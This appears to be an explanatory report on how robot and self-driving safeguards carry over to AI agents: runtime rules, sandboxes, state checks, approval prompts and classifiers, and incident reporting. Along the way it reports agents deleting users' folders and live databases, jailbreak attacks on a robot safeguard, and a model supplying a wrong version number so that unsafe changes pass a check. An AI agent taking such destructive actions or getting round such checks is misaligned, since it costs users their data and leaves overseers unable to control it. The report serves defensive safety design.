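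| Safeguard | In robots | In foundation-model agents | Evidence for the agent version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime check | Volvo's emergency braking | Rules that block a command or movement | Benchmarks with conflicting results |
| Operating limits | Mapped routes, speed and weather limits | Sandboxes, narrow permissions, separate test systems | Incident reports |
| Reading the real state | A drone's landing switch | Checking a record before and after changing it | Controlled experiments |
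| Asking a person | Remote assistance | Approval prompts | One company's tests |
| Replaying past failures | Running crash data through new software | Rerunning logged tasks | A few experiments |
| Mandatory incident reports | NHTSA's crash reports | Reports to regulators, mainly on severe harm | Too early to judge |

### Simplex: a simple controller behind a complex one

The best-known design for a runtime check is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001 in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. University of Illinois course slides, titled *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, show its three parts: a complex subsystem that performs well but is less reliable, a simple fallback that performs worse but is highly reliable, and logic that checks for danger and switches between them. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, says the system keeps the safety of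 the simple algorithm and gains the features of the complex one.

Sha illustrated the idea with sorting. A fast but unproven program sorts a list, and a short check tests whether the result is correct. If it isn't, a slow program that engineers have proved correct sorts the list again, so the final list is correct no matter how bad the fast program is.

A collision can't be undone, so the planner has to hand control to the fallback while the fallback can still prevent one. Suppose someone is standing in the road ahead of the car in the opening example. A hard stop takes just over 10 metres, so the planner can keep control until the car is that far from the person, and then the fallback must brake.

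Simplex suits learned planners because its safety argument concerns only the check and the fallback, so a developer can retrain or replace the planner without repeating the argument. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still bases its runtime checks on Simplex. But *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that a widely used way of certifying such systems breaks the promised independence between planner and check.

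### Rules that stop an agent

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) applies part of this design to language-model agents. It presents a small language for writing rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. The response can be to stop, ask the user, carry out a preset action or make the model reconsider.

One rule prevents damage from spilled liquids. Its trigger is the action "pour", its condition is that the target isn't on a list of things that may get wet, and its response is to stop. Suppose someone tells a simulated household robot to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop. The robot finds the mug, fills it, picks it up and finds the laptop. Just before it pours, the software checks the list, finds that "laptop" isn't there and ends the task. The robot may water a houseplant because houseplants are on the list. This rule covered 96 of the 250 dangerous household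 tasks in the study.

The list handles unknown objects more safely than Uber's software, which treated them as stationary. The pouring rule treats an unknown object as one that must stay dry. The robot will refuse to water a plant that isn't on the list, but that mistake does little harm.

Without the rules, the simulated robot completed up to 79% of the dangerous tasks, depending on the type of hazard, but with them it completed none. The rules also lowered its success rate on safe tasks from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking a rule took 1 to 3 milliseconds, in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds.

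In the software tests, an agent tried to run 422 programs in response to risky instructions, and the rules flagged 333 of them. In two of the 25 risk categories, the programs did not contain the flaw that the instruction called for. Excluding those two categories, the rules flagged 91% of the programs. The researchers inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 of them harmless and let them run.

A later test was less favourable. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied expert-written AgentSpec rules to other recorded runs. On code, the rules caught 37 of 38 dangerous runs but also flagged 31 safe ones. On household tasks, they raised no false alarms but missed 35 of 52 dangerous runs. The labels may explain part of the difference, because Ma and colleagues also counted a run as dangerous if the robot approached a hazard without precautions or ignored a collision risk. They also had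 a reason to look for weaknesses, since they were promoting a tool that improves such rules.

Broad rules have a similar problem with false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) cites a replay of recorded runs in which generic rules flagged about 70% of successful attacks on agents, but also 29.3% of harmless runs. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) notes that developers usually test each enforcement system on their own benchmark. It tested its own checks on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and found no significant effect.

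### Rules that depend on the scene

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a safeguard for robots controlled by language models. RoboGuard writes new constraints as the robot explores, because a fixed rule can't name a person the robot hasn't encountered yet. A second language model receives some general rules, such as not to harm anyone, and the robot's current map of places and objects. It turns the rules into precise constraints on where the robot may go and what it may do. A conventional program then compares the robot's plan with the constraints and replaces any plan that breaks them. The second model never receives the user's instructions, so a malicious user can't easily manipulate it.

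In one trial, researchers told a wheeled robot to find a person and drive into them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once a person was detected, RoboGuard added a constraint that kept the robot from approaching them.

The researchers mostly used prompts designed to defeat a language model's safety training. In simulation, the robot's planner accepted 92.3% of the harmful requests without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. The rate rose to 5.2% when the attacking software could read RoboGuard's internal state. The robot still completed every safe task. On a real robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 attacks, though with so few trials the true failure rate could still be as high as 8%.

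Most of the remaining failures happened because the second model wrote the wrong constraints. To write the right ones, it had to recognise, for example, that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. When the researchers stopped it from reasoning step by step, the attacks' success rate in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

RoboGuard also needs an accurate map, as Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge. It shares that map with the planner, so it can't protect someone the robot has failed to detect or has lost track of. Cruise's car lost track of the woman underneath it, and a check that used the same list of objects would have let the car pull over. Volvo's emergency braking was more independent of Uber's software because it had its own radar.

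### Learned drivers with separate checks

Driving companies have adopted this pairing for their own foundation models. Waymo reported in December 2025 that it pairs a learned driver with the separate trajectory check described earlier. In August 2026, it added that the check is also AI-based and uses methods such as reinforcement learning.

A check that uses AI differs from the one in Simplex, which is simple enough for engineers to prove correct. A learned check may catch subtler dangers, but it can miss others.

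Waymo's two accounts give no figures for how often the layer steps in or how often it is right to. The layer evidently didn't stop cars from illegally passing school buses. Either it had no suitable rule, or it relied on the same wrong information as the planner. In the Austin case of January 2026, the wrong information came from a remote assistant.

Nvidia, which sells driving systems to carmakers, chose a design closer to Simplex. The system it presented in January 2026 runs a learned end-to-end driver in parallel with a conventional modular one. A separate evaluator decides whether the learned driver's plan is safe enough and, if not, gives control to the conventional driver. This fallback is easier to inspect than the learned driver, but it is a complete driving program, far more complex than a sorting routine. Both drivers could also make the same mistake if they received the same wrong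 label for an object.

### Sandboxes and narrow permissions

A sandbox restricts which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. It is the software version of operating limits, and it works better in one respect, because a computer can enforce all of an agent's limits, however the agent models its surroundings. Uber relied on its operator to enforce most of the test car's limits.

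Narrow permissions and separate test systems apply the same principle to accounts and data. Narrower credentials would have kept PocketOS's live database out of the agent's reach, and a separate test database could have done the same for SaaStr's.

The evidence for these limits comes mostly from incidents such as the GPT-5.6 deletions, not from controlled tests. This shortage of tests matters less than it would for a learned check because the mechanism is simple. If the operating system refuses the agent access to a folder, the agent can't delete it.

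A sandbox also gets in the way of useful work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. Users who find that tedious may give the agent full access instead. Many of the users who lost files to GPT-5.6 had given it full access.

A sandbox also does not protect the files inside it. Gemini CLI lost track of Gupta's files in the folder he had asked it to reorganise, so any limit that allowed the job would also have allowed the mistake.

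### Checking that nothing has changed

Software agents can face the same problem Amazon's drones did when a crane went up after the morning scan. Someone may change a record after the agent reads it but before it acts. Zheng and colleagues tested several ways of catching such changes, using 16 operations such as restarting a job, deleting a file or revoking a user's access.

Suppose an agent reads that a saved copy of some data has passed its tests and decides to release it to users. Before the release, either a colleague records that the copy has now failed a test, which makes the release unsafe, or an auditor updates a note on the record, which makes no difference.

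Databases often give each record a version number that rises with every change. A version check blocks the release in both cases because the number has changed. A condition check verifies only that the copy has passed its tests and that the rules still allow its release, so it blocks the release only in the first case. For Amazon's drones, a version check would have grounded the fleet whenever anything near the base moved, while a condition check would have tested whether the route was still clear.

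In tests on a real database, both checks prevented every unsafe change they were designed to prevent. When the researchers forced a conflict, an agent with no check made an unsafe change 45.5% of the time. The version check blocked 80% of the harmless cases, while the condition check blocked none. As a result, 74% of all operations ended safely and successfully with the condition check, compared with 38% with the version check.

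Like any fixed list, the condition check can miss hazards that aren't on it. Zheng and colleagues also tested it on five hazards that their conditions didn't cover, and it missed all five. Uber's list of pedestrian goals failed in the same way when someone crossed away from a crosswalk.

An independent check also loses much of its value if the planner supplies the reading, which here was the record's version number. In 44% of its proposals, one small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had just read. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the record's new version, so the check let an unsafe change through. This happened in 4.9% of decisions across the three models in the main test, but never when the surrounding software stored the number instead.

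### Reading back the result

An agent may not know whether its action worked. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, gives the example of a request that succeeds on the server but whose reply gets lost. The agent receives only a timeout, just as it would if the request had failed, so it can't work out which happened by reasoning better. If the request was a payment, the customer may pay twice if the agent tries again, or not at all if it doesn't.

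The remedy is to check the real state before retrying. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) tested this in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, using a small Gemini model in a simulator that produced timeouts, delayed updates and half-finished changes. In one task, the agent had to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message. At the highest fault rate, an agent that simply retried repeated an action in 72% of runs and completed the task correctly in 64%. When software checked the state before each retry, the agent repeated an action in 20% of runs and completed the task correctly in 100%.

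Each of those figures comes from only 25 runs, but repeats fell similarly on a second task, from 76% to 20%. The safer system also attached a unique key to each request to let the server recognise duplicates, so the check doesn't account for all of the improvement. In a separate comparison, an agent that checked but never retried did about as well as one that checked and retried.

A read-back can be wrong if it comes from an outdated copy of the data. The direct height reading on Amazon's drones was also false. Mansoor and colleagues also had to write a check for each task by hand, and a check that tests only whether an invoice exists would miss one with the wrong amount.

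Some errors are easier to prevent than to detect. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to insert text "after line 12" of a file. If someone has added a line since the agent read the file, the text goes in the wrong place without any error message, and later tests may not cover that part of the file. Requiring the agent to quote the line it expects to find there would expose the mistake before the edit.

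Wang tested read-back on three newer models, in tasks where the reply misreported the result. Read-back reduced false final reports by 48 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 35 for Qwen 3.7 Plus. It made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, which already reported uncertain results cautiously enough to avoid the errors in the test. But GPT-5.6 was also the model that deleted users' home folders, apparently without checking where a setting pointed, and a cautious final report can't prevent a deletion that has already happened.

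Other safeguards in Wang's experiments helped every model. When a connection broke partway through a job, all three models recovered every time if the software let them resume the job, and never otherwise. The tasks were designed to trigger these failures, so the results don't measure how often they occur in ordinary use.

### Asking a person

Coding agents commonly ask for approval before they run a command or change a file. This resembles a robotaxi's request to remote assistance, but an agent may ask dozens of times in an hour. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

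In a test with dangerous commands, human testers stopped only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, according to Hyrax, a software site that summarised Anthropic's data. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People who rarely need to step in tend to stop paying attention, as Uber's operator did in Tempe.

People seem to review more carefully when the decision is larger. Hyrax reports that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of the individual prompts. A plan is easier to judge than a single command because it states what the agent is trying to do. An agent would probably use a person's attention better if it asked once before a job, and again only before an irreversible step, than if it asked every time.

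Anthropic has instead given most of the job to an automatic classifier, which since August 2026 has by default decided which commands Claude Code blocks on most individual and team plans. It stopped 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and its performance didn't decline during a session. On these figures, the old prompts were a weak safeguard, although Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, and the 11% that the classifier missed is still a lot of dangerous commands.

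An attentive person can still give the wrong answer if the question omits relevant facts. If an agent asks "Delete the staging volume?" without mentioning that the volume also holds live data, the person may approve the deletion by mistake. The software could itself look up facts such as what the volume contains and when someone last used it, and include them with the question.

### Replaying past failures

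Uber ran the data from the Tempe crash through its new software to test its repairs. Waymo routinely runs this kind of test. An AI "critic" searches driving logs for poor behaviour, engineers generate better alternatives and train the driving software on them, and the simulator tests the result. Waymo warns that replaying a recording isn't enough, because the recorded traffic doesn't respond to what the car now does, so its simulator makes other road users react.

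This is easier for software agents. A developer can restore a copy of the files as they were before a failure and let the agent work on them, and each command will have the same effect on the copy as it would have had on the original. A test based on the Gemini CLI incident would start with the same folder and make the command to create a new folder fail again, and the agent would pass if it noticed the failure.

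Passing a replay once is weak evidence, though, because a language model can act differently each time. If an agent makes a mistake in 5% of runs, it has a 36% chance of getting through 20 replays without making it (0.95²⁰). Zheng and colleagues reduced this problem by recording 3,456 proposed actions and replaying the same ones against each check. This compares the checks fairly, but it doesn't test how an agent would respond after a check blocked it.

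Repairing rules to fit past failures can also make them worse. The AutoSpec tool starts with expert rules and revises them using runs that people have labelled safe or dangerous. On code it hadn't used for the revisions, it missed no dangerous runs and flagged only two safe ones. A version with a cruder way of choosing revisions eliminated the false alarms but missed 26 of 38 dangerous runs, while the original rules missed one. The cruder version had fitted the old examples too closely, which only new examples could reveal.

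### Safety standards and incident reports

Two standards for automated vehicles require a developer to look for failures before they happen. ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system's design or performance falls short, or when people misuse it in foreseeable ways. The developer has to identify the conditions that could trigger such a hazard, reduce the risk and test the result. The standard classifies situations as known or unknown and as safe or hazardous, and the aim is to make both the known and unknown hazardous groups acceptably small.

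UL 4600, an American standard that Koopman helped to write, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that a vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. A developer who claims that the car yields to pedestrians must also support the claims this depends on, such as that the car recognises people in unusual clothing. The standard requires an independent assessment, and the developer must keep measuring after launch whether the assumptions still hold. It doesn't prescribe a particular design or a pass mark.

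Neither standard covers coding agents, but the method would carry over. The incidents described earlier suggest triggering conditions such as a command that fails silently, an outdated document, or a database used for both testing and live operation. In a safety case for a deletion tool, a developer might claim that the agent can't erase the only copy of anything, and cite tests of both the backups and the agent.

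Incident reporting has only partly carried over. Under NHTSA's standing order, a company must report a qualifying crash whether or not its software was at fault, which makes it harder for the company to explain the crash away.

The newer AI laws focus on more severe harm. As signed in September 2025, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. That term mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so none of the deletions described earlier would qualify. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. These include serious harm to property, so the loss of a company's customer database might count. The reports go to regulators, and the Act doesn't require their publication.

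The public record therefore still depends on volunteers, such as those who run the AI Incident Database, and on users who post about their losses. A rule modelled on NHTSA's could require a report whenever live data disappears within a set time of an agent's command, whoever was to blame. It would also need to collect the number of commands agents run, which corresponds to the mileage missing from NHTSA's crash data.

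### Where the comparison with robots breaks down

A runtime check needs a measurable condition. Software can test whether an object is on a list or a car is within 10 metres, but it can't directly test whether a file is "unnecessary". Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 model to write AgentSpec rules from general safety guidelines, and it did worst when the guideline was vague. When told not to pour liquids in ways that cause unsafe results, it wrote a rule that banned all pouring. Its rule for keeping unsuitable objects off the stove didn't flag a kettle full of wine as dangerous.

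*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) draws a similar distinction for agents that manage cloud computers. Safeguards for physical controllers usually enforce formal limits on the system's state. A gate on an agent's proposed changes can enforce a procedure, such as requiring several reviews, but the judgement about whether a change makes sense is still probabilistic.

The other difficulty is providing a fallback. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) observes that foundation-model systems increasingly have layers of checks, but typically lack certified operating regions and a verified fallback to take over outside them. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) considers how to adapt such designs to language models an open question. Sha could fall back on a slower, proven sorting program, but no equivalent exists for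 tidying an unfamiliar project folder.

Most agent safeguards therefore block an action and leave the agent to find another way. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that blocking individual unsafe actions doesn't ensure that the whole task ends safely. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar problem in driving, where existing checks focus on dangers such as collisions rather than on whether the vehicle can still complete its journey.

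*Soteria* (2026) describes a system that verifies a fallback plan before the agent starts and directs the agent back to that plan whenever a check blocks a command. In the paper's tests, agents using the system broke no rules and completed 1.7 times as many tasks as with the best competing methods. The system guarantees compliance only with written rules, and a language model drafts the first version of those.

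Stopping is also less clearly safe for a software agent than for a car. A car's engineers can define a safe place to stop, such as the side of the road, although the car can still stop in a bad one. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records may leave some in the old system, some in the new one and some in both.

Software can undo some changes, whereas physical AI has no "reboot or reload or refresh", as Waymo's Thirumalai told Axios. A database can group several changes into a transaction and cancel them all if one fails, so the agent can stop with none of them applied. But this works only for changes the database controls. If an agent stops after emailing half of a company's customers, it can't take those emails back, and the other half still haven't received theirs. The developer has to decide before such a job begins whether an interrupted agent should stop, finish or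 send a correction.
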